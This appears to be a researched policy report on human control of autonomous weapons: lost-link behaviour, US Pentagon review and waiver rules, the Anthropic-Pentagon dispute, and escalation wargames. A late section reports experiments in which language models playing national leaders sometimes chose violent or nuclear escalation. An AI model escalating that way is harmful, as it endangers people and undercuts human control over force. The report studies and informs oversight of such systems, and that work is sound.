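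The best-supported claim is that software helps some drones complete part of a mission. According to CSIS, navigation assistance and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine. A drone with either function doesn't necessarily select its own target, because navigation assistance can keep a jammed drone on course and recognition software may only highlight a vehicle for the pilot. CSIS doesn't report how often either function takes over after jamming.

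The drones in Operation Spiderweb reportedly carried software for finishing strikes on targets that operators had selected. The 2012 American rule would have allowed this. But the software's presence doesn't show how many of the strikes relied on it.

Russia's V2U drone would go further if it selects targets without an operator, but the evidence for this is weaker. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but offers no test results, technical findings or strike records to support the claim. Just Security relied partly on Ukrainian intelligence, which may have good access to crashed drones but belongs to one side in the war.

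Even a captured drone's software could show only that the drone was able to choose a target, not that it had done so in a particular attack. Stronger evidence would be a series of accurate strikes, made without any radio link, on vehicles that arrived after the drones had taken off. No operator could have selected those vehicles before launch or by radio during the flight.

CSIS attributes Russia's lead partly to its having fewer ethical and regulatory limits than the West. That may be right, but the paper doesn't describe Russia's or Ukraine's rules for drones that lose contact. The public evidence supports the conclusion that drones are used in this war to finish strikes their operators had chosen. The claim that drones also select new targets independently is credible but weakly documented.

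### Should jamming stop an attack?

If a weapon always aborts when it loses contact with its operator, the enemy has a reason to jam it, but if it always carries on, jamming removes human control.

Suppose a commander sends 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60 of them. An operator had already selected targets for 30 of those 60. If every drone without a link aborts, 40 can still attack. If drones may finish strikes on selected targets, 70 can attack. If they may also search for new targets, all 100 can attack, but software alone chooses the targets for 30 of them. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, those 30 drones make an average of 1.5 mistaken attacks.

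Some of those mistakes might have happened anyway, since operators often miss a machine's errors. But if testers measured the 5% error rate in good conditions, the rate may be much higher when the enemy is using decoys and jamming navigation.

The military case for continuing is that if drones abort when they lose contact, a jammer can protect a whole area from them, perhaps far more cheaply than guns or missiles could. An automatic abort also isn't necessarily the most humane choice, because a force whose drones all turn back may have to attack with something worse, such as less accurate artillery, or send its own soldiers.

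The argument against letting a weapon continue its attack after losing contact is that the enemy could then decide, by jamming, when a human supervises it. An enemy might jam only to protect its troops, without considering how the drones will respond. It might also use decoys, knowing that no operator can check the picture and object. In both cases, people near the target lose whatever protection the operator provided, and they have no say in the jamming.

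Letting drones finish strikes that an operator recently approved is a sensible compromise. The enemy gains less by jamming late in the attack, and people still choose the targets. The compromise doesn't remove the dilemma, because the enemy can jam earlier, before operators have selected any targets. A second radio, a relay aircraft or a cable may keep some drones in contact without giving the software more authority.

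The commander can also vary the response to lost contact by place and target. Searching for warships in an empty stretch of sea carries much less risk to civilians than searching for trucks in a town. Before launch, the commander needs to set the limits on time and area that would make such a search acceptable, because nobody can tighten them once contact is lost.

The people who approve a weapon should also consider how often its link will fail. A lost-link response used on one flight in 50 is a backup for rare faults, but if the link fails on 60 flights in 100, the response is how the weapon normally fights, and they should judge it as such. The 2023 Directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, which could lead reviewers to treat jamming as an exception even where the enemy jams every day.

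A good test is whether the commander would have launched the same weapon at the same place with its radio off from the start. If so, the commander has already accepted that it may select targets unsupervised, and losing the link changes little. If not, jamming does not justify letting it search for new targets. Aborting will sometimes mean the mission fails, but an attacker can often try again.

### When contact returns

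When a drone regains contact, its operator first needs to know whether it is about to strike, what it is aiming at and how much time remains to stop it. The operator can get a general picture of the battlefield afterwards.

Next, the operator needs to know whether the drone fired while it was out of contact, and at what. The display should also show how long the link was down, when the drone last detected its target, and whether the approval has expired. If the enemy may have interfered with navigation, the display should show a warning beside the drone's reported position. For the truck, a useful message might read: "Out of contact four minutes. No weapon fired. Truck last seen three minutes ago. Approval expired. Circling."

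American policy covers this kind of reporting only in general terms. The 2012 Directive required "traceable feedback on system status", and the 2023 version requires "transparent feedback". Neither lists what a weapon must report after a period without contact. A status message such as "Link restored" could be accurate and still give the operator almost no useful information.

Delayed commands are another danger. Suppose the operator pressed "approve" just as the link failed, and the network stored the message and delivered it four minutes later. The drone could then act on an outdated decision. Each command should include the time the operator sent it, and the drone should discard any that are too old and report that it has done so. It should still obey a late order to stop. Obeying may waste an attack, but ignoring the order could kill someone the operator was trying to protect.

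When the radio link returns, an operator needs time to understand the situation before resuming supervision, and it may be a different operator from the one who lost contact. The drone should therefore keep to its lost-link response, without starting any new attack, until an operator has reviewed its status and confirmed the handover. The system should also check that the confirmation comes from a genuine operator, because an enemy could be sending the signal.

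The confirmation has to make clear what happens next. In 2003 a Patriot director ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire at once. A button marked "resume" could cause the same confusion, since it might mean that the operator is watching again or that the drone may attack again. Resuming supervision and permitting attacks should be separate commands.

When a jammer switches off, many drones may reconnect at the same time and have to wait for the operator's attention. The software should show the operator any drone that is about to strike first, and keep the others from attacking until their turn comes. Drones that have already fired shouldn't wait long either, because their recordings may be the only evidence of what they hit, and may show a mistake that the remaining drones are about to repeat.

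## Who may remove the operator, and by what procedure?

In the US armed forces, a commander in the field may let a weapon fire without an operator's approval only if superiors have already allowed that use. National policy permits a type of weapon, and officials in Washington approve a particular weapon of that type. Rules of engagement limit where and against what a force may use it. Within those limits, the commander orders the operating mode and the operator sets it.

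### From Washington to the ship

Hypothetical American drones circle over the sea and attack any enemy warship they recognise. The 2023 Directive requires senior review because the drones attack instead of defending. In this example, the reviewers approve them for use against warships in open water. When a war starts, a higher headquarters issues rules of engagement that confine the drones to one stretch of sea. The captain of a destroyer then decides whether to launch them, how long they may search, and whether they need human approval before striking. An operator enters those limits and launches the drones.

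People at each level can tighten the limits set by the level above but can't loosen them. The captain can demand approval for every strike, shorten the search or decide not to launch the drones. But neither the captain nor the captain's admiral can send them after trucks on the coast, because nobody has approved the weapon for trucks or for use over land.

Air-defence commanders also use standard control orders. In US and NATO doctrine, "weapons hold" lets crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. These orders are separate from the weapon's mode. A battery in automatic mode follows its settings, so changing the order from "free" to "tight" doesn't affect what it fires at until the crew changes the settings to match.

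The Directive doesn't specify what rank may order automatic fire. The armed services and field commands decide that. A sensible procedure would make supervision easier to restore than to remove. For example, only the captain could order automatic fire, but any operator who sees a friendly aircraft could stop the firing.

### How a permission ends

A superior can withdraw permission to fire automatically at any time, as the Air Force did with the Patriot crews in 2003, but the order has to reach the crew. A headquarters might authorise automatic fire at noon and learn at 12:40 that friendly aircraft will pass overhead at 13:00. If the radio has failed, the cancellation never arrives and the battery stays in automatic mode. If the permission expired unless renewed every half hour, it would run out before the aircraft came.

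Automatic expiry is also risky because the radio may fail during a real missile attack. A local commander could therefore be allowed to renew permission for a missile defence, while permission for attack drones lapses.

The 2023 Directive sets no expiry date for senior approval, so an approval remains valid until the weapon or its intended use changes too much.

### Senior review, step by step

An armed service that wants an autonomous weapon first has to work out whether the weapon needs senior review. According to Scharre, it wasn't clear where to ask under the 2012 Directive. The 2023 version created a working group that can advise on the question but doesn't decide it. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, buying, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

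If the weapon needs review, the service sends its request to the under secretary for policy. Three officials must then agree before formal development, and three must agree again before fielding.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Start formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Field the weapon | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
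| Waive the review | Deputy secretary of defense, at the request of any one of these four officials |

At both stages, the three check the design, the risks of failure and the legal review, among other things, and each has a veto.

Engineers can build and test early prototypes without senior approval, because the first review is required only before formal development. In a large programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering the weapon for production. In smaller programmes, it begins after a preliminary design review. The second review is required before fielding, which means making a weapon available for real operations, even if it is still a prototype. A service therefore can't avoid the second review by calling a drone experimental and sending it to war.

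### Which changes need a new review?

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved and the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of that approval. Scharre calls this addition to the 2023 text particularly consequential.

Giving the anti-ship drone a better battery probably wouldn't require a new review. Sending it into a strait full of ferries or adding patrol boats to its target list could, because that would change its environment or its targets. The drone might also need a new review if the enemy started disguising fishing boats as warships, even though the drone itself hadn't changed.

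The Directive doesn't define "substantially", which gives the services some discretion. Frequent software updates make the term harder to apply, because ten updates may each look trivial yet together produce a very different weapon. Under the Directive, the baseline is the weapon that officials approved, so reviewers should compare the tenth update with that version, not with the ninth.

Unless an exemption applies, a service also can't avoid review by promising to leave a weapon's autonomous mode switched off.

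### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 version of the directive, the two under secretaries then involved and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver. The 2023 version lists four officials and replaces "and" with "or". Scharre concludes that, in theory, any one of them can now ask without the others' agreement.

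The waiver covers the senior review and its checks, including the senior officials' check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Lawyers must still do that review, because other Pentagon directives separately require it. The Directive's requirements for testing and for a design that allows human judgment also still apply, as does the law of war.

The Directive doesn't define the urgent need that justifies a waiver, and a force at war can nearly always claim one. The waiver is also most tempting when a weapon is new and its makers have hurried the testing, which is when review is most useful. With the change to "or", an official who can't persuade two colleagues can now take the request to the deputy secretary without them. The text also sets no end date for a waiver, so one could last for years after the emergency.

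Defenders of the waiver can reply that a review may take too long in wartime. If enemy jamming suddenly made a force's drones useless, and software that let them choose targets were ready, many soldiers might die because of a review lasting months. The deputy secretary also outranks all four officials who can request a waiver, so a named senior official is still responsible for the decision.

That is a good argument for having a waiver, but not for leaving it open-ended. The Directive doesn't prevent the three reviewers from meeting the same afternoon, so a waiver saves time mainly when the evidence they need doesn't exist yet. In that case, the deputy secretary should at least set a date by which the reviewers must see that evidence.

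The White House already places similar limits on exceptions to its rules on AI suppliers. Its June 2026 memorandum lets agencies make exceptions, including for "operational imperatives", but caps each one at one year and requires a written report within 30 days. The same two limits would suit the weapons waiver.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the Directive. This makes it harder to grant waivers in secret, although Congress does not have to tell the public about them.

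### What is known about the reviews

There seems to be no public record of anyone using the waiver, and little is known about the reviews. In March 2019, more than six years after the first Directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* contrasts that answer with officials' repeated refusals to discuss particular weapons after the 2023 revision. One unnamed defence expert said in August 2023 that the process had started, but wouldn't give details because it was classified.

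The figure may be zero because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or because nobody had asked whether a proposed weapon needed it, since the procurement process included no step for this until 2023.

Just Security argues that, on a natural reading of the Directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It has found no reports that such weapons have been deployed, but no official denial either. The Directive doesn't settle whether they have been, because it allows them once the required officials have approved. Just Security also says that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

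According to the Congressional Research Service, a law requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members of those committees should therefore know more about these decisions.

### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the Directive passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon appears to have published no revision by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. Nobody outside the government can say what a new version would change.

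The Pentagon could have revised the Directive without publishing the revision. It has to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change, but not the public. The White House also ordered a classified annex to its memorandum by the same September deadline.

The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep, speed up or abolish senior review. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for details. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Both could be right, because a reliable weapon can still attack people its commander would have spared.

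According to CSIS, the memorandum puts the Directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews could keep the rules current as the software changes. But a weapon usually takes years to develop, so a drone might enter development under one version of the Directive and face its fielding review under another. The Pentagon will need to specify which version applies.

### Can a supplier insist on an operator?

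A company can try to keep an operator in place by requiring one as a condition of selling its software. Anthropic did this with Claude, and the Pentagon objected.

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards, which also covered domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

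Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier has some standing to argue this, because it has seen its model fail in tests that a customer may never run. It may also reasonably refuse to help with something it considers dangerous.

The government argues that it, not a company, should decide, because voters can remove a president and a president can dismiss a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's management. Commanders also need to know that their software will work during an operation. The White House memorandum therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that this would stop a company from withdrawing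 a deployed model even if it had safety concerns. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

Courts have divided over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court decided whether a model is fit to fire without an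 operator, because both cases concerned the designations.

The dispute combines two powers that should be considered separately. If a supplier could switch off a model during a battle, weapons and crews might suddenly lose something they relied on, much as they would if a link were lost. The government has good reason to prevent that. A supplier that refuses a use before signing the contract does not create this danger, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The distinction is less clear if the supplier has trained the model to refuse certain tasks, since the refusal would then come during the operation.

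A supplier's conditions are a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and a competitor may offer a similar model without them. If companies must accept any lawful use, any limit has to come from the law. But the Directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and Congress has not yet passed a law requiring an operator.

### The defence bill for 2027

The Senate's draft defence bill would go some way towards such a law. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved it by 18 votes to 9. The bill would require that weapons allow supervision and would write the existing senior review into law.

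It would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes this provision as Senator Mark Kelly's way of keeping authority over lethal force with people. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody is watching. The rule on supervision concerns what the weapon must allow, so a commander might still choose not to assign an operator.

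Liang also lists demands that weapons have a fail-safe way to return to manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would record failures and near misses, which could help show how often operators stop mistaken shots. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

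NOTUS says that the draft doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. The draft specifies a good deal about the equipment, but not how much time an operator should have before a strike or what the operator must know by then.

If the final law requires senior review without mentioning waivers, the deputy secretary may also lose the power to waive the review. The deputy secretary can waive a Pentagon policy, but not a statute unless Congress allows it.

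None of this is law yet. The House version was sparer and directed the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the Directive, but left it more freedom. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both versions. The House published its own text the same day, and differences remain, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The June provisions on human judgment may not survive unchanged. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does include sections on standards for networked, autonomous counter-drone weapons and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

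### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each armed service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

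The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. Congress must authorize a new combatant command. If it doesn't act, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

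The new command's approved mission is mostly to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply, and the published plans don't give its commander a vote in senior review. The command could still influence who removes the operator. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which might let it develop weapons and submit them for review itself, as Special Operations Command can.

Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate's draft proposes a similar command under a four-star general. The command would write doctrine and train forces, but would use its weapons in operations through the other combatant commands. The new headquarters might therefore write the standard procedure for removing an operator, while a regional commander would still decide whether to use that procedure in a particular war.

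### Rules in other countries

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision in real time or limits set beforehand, so the policy also allows for a weapon that nobody watches. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that projects follow its ethical principles. JSP 936 covers AI of every kind, while the American Directive covers only weapons, including those with simple software.

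NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify who may order automatic fire. NATO members keep their own rules, so a commander with batteries from two countries might be allowed to put only one country's batteries in automatic mode.

In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, Australia described its approach as a "system of control", in which people exercise control in layers, through design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and command. This comes closest to the chain of permissions in the American system. The drawback of any such chain is that each person may assume someone else has checked the weapon properly.

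China told the same forum in 2022 that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but it described them very narrowly. Such weapons would have, among other features, no human control at any point in the mission and no way to be stopped once started. A drone with a working abort button could fall outside that description even if nobody was ready to press it. Russia has argued in Geneva that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

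These diplomatic positions reveal little about practice. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but offers no evidence. Reports about Russia's V2U drone give the charge some support, though they don't show who authorised its use. Neither China nor Russia appears to have published a procedure that names the officials who may approve an autonomous weapon or the commanders who may let it attack unsupervised.

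## Which planning criteria justify less human involvement?

A commander can most easily justify less human involvement when the weapon attacks only equipment that is easy to recognise, in a place with few civilians, where little will change before the weapon stops operating. Eight criteria matter: the type of target, the likely presence of civilians, the stability of the surroundings, the limits on time, area and number of strikes, the harm from a wrong strike, the ability to recall the weapon, urgency, and the risk of escalation. No official document seems to list all eight, and none gives a formula for weighing them.

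### Controls on the weapon, the setting and the human role

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers most of these criteria. It sorts controls into three groups. Controls on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with how much force. Controls on the setting keep civilians and friendly forces away, for instance with an exclusion zone at sea. Controls on the human role let someone supervise, veto or abort.

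Stricter controls of one kind can partly make up for weaker controls of another. Boulanin and colleagues want tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings when a ship defends itself against many missiles, because people are too slow to properly supervise that defence. For the same reason, they think a planner who expects the enemy to jam the communications link should narrow the list of targets before launch.

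At a workshop in June 2019, experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, varying the sensors, the targets and the civilians nearby. No single combination of controls suited every mission, and most missions needed all three kinds of control. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon that attacks people would probably always need live human control. They accept that supervision might be unnecessary "in some narrow circumstances" for weapons that attack equipment. The workshop is good evidence of what experts consider relevant, but it didn't measure how many wrong strikes each control prevents.

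Thorough supervision also takes a lot of people. The study cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A hundred drones with one weapon each would need 201 people. Armed forces want swarms in order to use fewer operators, so they are unlikely to accept that number and will have to rely more on limiting the weapon and the setting.

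### The reasons behind the criteria

The type of target matters because some targets are much harder to mistake than others. An anti-ship missile in flight has no civilian use and can't surrender, whereas a truck could belong to anyone and a soldier can surrender at any moment. Software recognises targets by features such as heat, speed, weight or shape, which don't show whether a truck is carrying shells or flour.

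If the software can't tell military trucks from civilian ones, the planner can try to keep civilian trucks out of the area. This is easier at sea or in the air, where a navy can declare an exclusion zone and enforce it. Warnings on land have a poor record, and a planner shouldn't rely on one that nobody enforces. Armies put fences and signs around minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

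Stable surroundings make it more likely that the planner's information will still be accurate when the weapon strikes. Stability also matters for the software's reliability. ARI warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce confident but wrong results in another. Moving a weapon from desert to farmland could therefore make it less reliable even if both places had no civilians.

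The harm from a wrong strike depends on the warhead and on what is nearby. A small warhead that hits the wrong truck may kill the driver, while a large one may also kill people at a market beside the road. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 Directive requires senior reviewers to check, before formal development, that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The checks required before fielding don't include this one, but they do require testing that reflects the consequences of an unintended engagement. Neither set of checks applies to defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review.

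If a weapon can be recalled, the commander can accept more uncertainty at launch, because someone can still act on new information. Recall is most useful on long flights and least useful when the enemy jams the communications link.

Unlike the other criteria, urgency does not make a mission safer. There may be no time to supervise, or people may die if the commander waits, but the commander still needs other reasons to believe that the weapon will hit the right targets.

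### How limits on time, area and strikes work

Suppose drones are searching farmland for military trucks. At the start, each 20 square km contains one civilian truck that the software would mistake for a target, and one more arrives in each 20 square km every hour. A two-hour search of 40 square km would encounter six of these trucks, two at the start and four later.

| Search | Trucks there at the start | Trucks that arrive later | Total |
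|---|---|---|---|
| 40 square km for 2 hours | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 square km for 1 hour | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 square km for 2 hours | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this example, halving the area helps more than halving the time. A time limit can't make a crowded area safe, because even in a short search the drones encounter the trucks that were there when it began. If the planner requires new approval after two strikes, the drones can hit at most two wrong trucks before then, however bad the software is.

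The 2023 Directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended, but sets no numerical limits. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get operator input, and if it has also lost its link, it must stop. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That rules out a drone that searches for targets anywhere until it runs out of fuel. But a commander who intended a month-long search of an entire sea would still satisfy this particular rule. A cap on the number of strikes could count among the Directive's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", but the text doesn't require one.

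The newest planning guidance seems to be a revision of American targeting doctrine that became known in June 2026. The available account is *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that relays Western media coverage of an internal Pentagon document. The doctrine reportedly states that people initiate actions under current rules, but describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It apparently adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an interest in making American plans look alarming, and its report mentions no criteria for when the change would be acceptable.

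### Moving human judgment into the plan

A good plan can replace some of what a supervising operator does. An operator who would refuse any strike near a school can draw a no-strike circle around it beforehand. One who would distrust an hour-old sighting can make the approval expire after ten minutes. If only one kind of launcher is worth attacking, the target list can leave out everything else. These decisions may be better than live ones, because the planner has time to consult a lawyer or compare maps. But a plan can't include instructions for situations the planner didn't imagine.

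Commanders control more of the planning for some weapons than for others. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) contrasts Aegis, for which commanders create specific limits for each mission, with Patriot, whose crews choose from modes that engineers programmed in advance. A Patriot commander who relies on planning therefore relies largely on what the designers expected.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, makes a strong case that planning is already the main form of human control. Her research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. *Autonomous weapons*, her 2018 post for the ICRC's blog, follows an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

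Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies within range and presses the release switch when a computer indicates the moment. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

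Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that diplomats have embraced the phrase "meaningful human control" although nobody knows what it means. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see some use in the vagueness, because it helps governments keep talking, but they also try to define the phrase more precisely. If human control required someone to look at the target during the attack, a routine mission in which nobody does so would not qualify. Ekelhof argues that control is instead spread among the people who approve the target, estimate the harm and choose the weapon.

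Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* extends the argument to the question of who is to blame. In its scenario, an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, and the public asks only whether the operator had control. The article also calls for scrutiny of the designers and the campaign planner, who had authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas. That is sensible, since an operator can do little about a plan that put the weapon in the wrong place.

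Critics can reply that the F-16 pilot shows how weak human control has become. Ekelhof quotes the campaign group Article 36, which says that pressing a fire button when prompted by a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not real control.

The F-16 case is also limited because people chose the target, a single compound that couldn't move. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Planners can study the buildings around one compound, but if the weapon were searching for trucks, they would have to estimate the harm at every point in 40 square km, at every minute of the search. Ekelhof shows that control doesn't always require live watching, but not that planning is enough when software picks the target.

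Boulanin and colleagues insist that decisions at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for controls at the point of use. Planners working in the morning can't foresee that a bus will break down beside a rocket launcher at noon. Longer operations make this problem worse because they leave more time for civilians to arrive or soldiers to surrender.

One practical option is for an operator to watch the area instead of each weapon. For example, one person using a surveillance drone to watch the road out of a town could cancel an entire mission if a bus appeared, without having to follow each of its twenty attack drones. That person would need a reliable link to all the attack drones, or their approval to attack would have to expire soon enough that they stopped by themselves before the bus reached the area.

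### RAND's wargame on escalation

Limits that protect bystanders may not prevent a wider war. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from an unintended event, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act unintentionally provokes the other side. A drone that sinks the wrong ship could cause accidental escalation, but even sinking the intended ship could cause inadvertent escalation.

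The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, they may lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar fear of "flash wars". The Forge, an Australian military education site, reports the opposite argument, that uncrewed weapons are less likely to escalate a conflict because they put fewer soldiers at risk. Its own paper, however, concludes that these weapons are destabilising.

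*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a paper by the American research organisation RAND, explores the question with a wargame. Players represented countries in a future East Asian crisis in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the players' moves.

In the wargame, the United States began with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. China later took its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine,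 which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and sent machines to the front, while China relied more on machines for decisions and had more people in harm's way. RAND judged China's mix much more likely to lead to escalation, because people had less chance to intervene and losses meant deaths. But the more cautious mix left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

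RAND's summary states that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important. The Americans couldn't make sense of the AI's blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft was a minor escalation. Slower machines wouldn't necessarily have prevented either problem.

The game was exploratory, and its result depended on the players. RAND didn't report a matching game without autonomous weapons, so nobody can tell how much these weapons changed the outcome. The game is more useful for finding ways a crisis might go wrong than for estimating how likely they are. RAND recommended wargaming more scenarios.

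It also suggested that a weapon's autonomy setting can serve as a signal, because players changed their settings to show resolve. This resembles nuclear brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately raises the risk of disaster to make an enemy back down. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) connects the debates over brinkmanship and AI in nuclear command. The signal works only if the enemy notices and understands it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

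Later tests have mostly put language models in the place of national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4, could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model determined the consequences. All five showed statistically significant initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

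Those models are now well behind the best available, and they played governments instead of controlling weapons, so the results can't show how a ship's missile defence would behave. The results are more relevant to software that advises commanders. A study of simulated nuclear crises, quoted in Computer Weekly, predicts that AI will play a growing role in "target selection, escalation assessment and crisis communication", though perhaps never with authority to launch.

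### A ship at sea and trucks near a town

In a war, the captain of a destroyer far from land might allow automatic fire at low, fast objects within 25 km for the next half hour. Another commander might want to send twenty drones to hunt for two hours for truck-mounted rocket launchers in 40 square km of farmland beside a town, without approving each strike.

| Criterion | Defending the ship | Hunting trucks near the town |
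|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Missiles in flight | Trucks that resemble civilian ones |
| Civilians | Few, though airliners may pass overhead | Many, coming and going |
| Surroundings | Few objects, but new aircraft can appear | Traffic changes all the time |
| Limits | Half an hour, 25 km, a narrow target profile | Two hours, 40 square km, up to twenty strikes |
| Harm from a wrong strike | Possibly an aircraft full of people | Drivers and people nearby |
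| Recall | A few seconds at most | Possible until the enemy jams the link |
| Urgency | Very high | High only if a launcher is about to fire |
| Escalation | Limited in open war, serious in a peacetime stand-off | Usually limited in a war already under way |

The case for automatic fire is much stronger for the ship, even though it does worse on recall and a single mistake could kill far more people. The captain can reduce that danger by narrowing the target profile, for example to fast objects just above the waves. This excludes airliners at cruising height, and an operator can judge everything else. The Vincennes shot down an airliner over water in 1988, so being at sea doesn't guarantee that civilians are absent.

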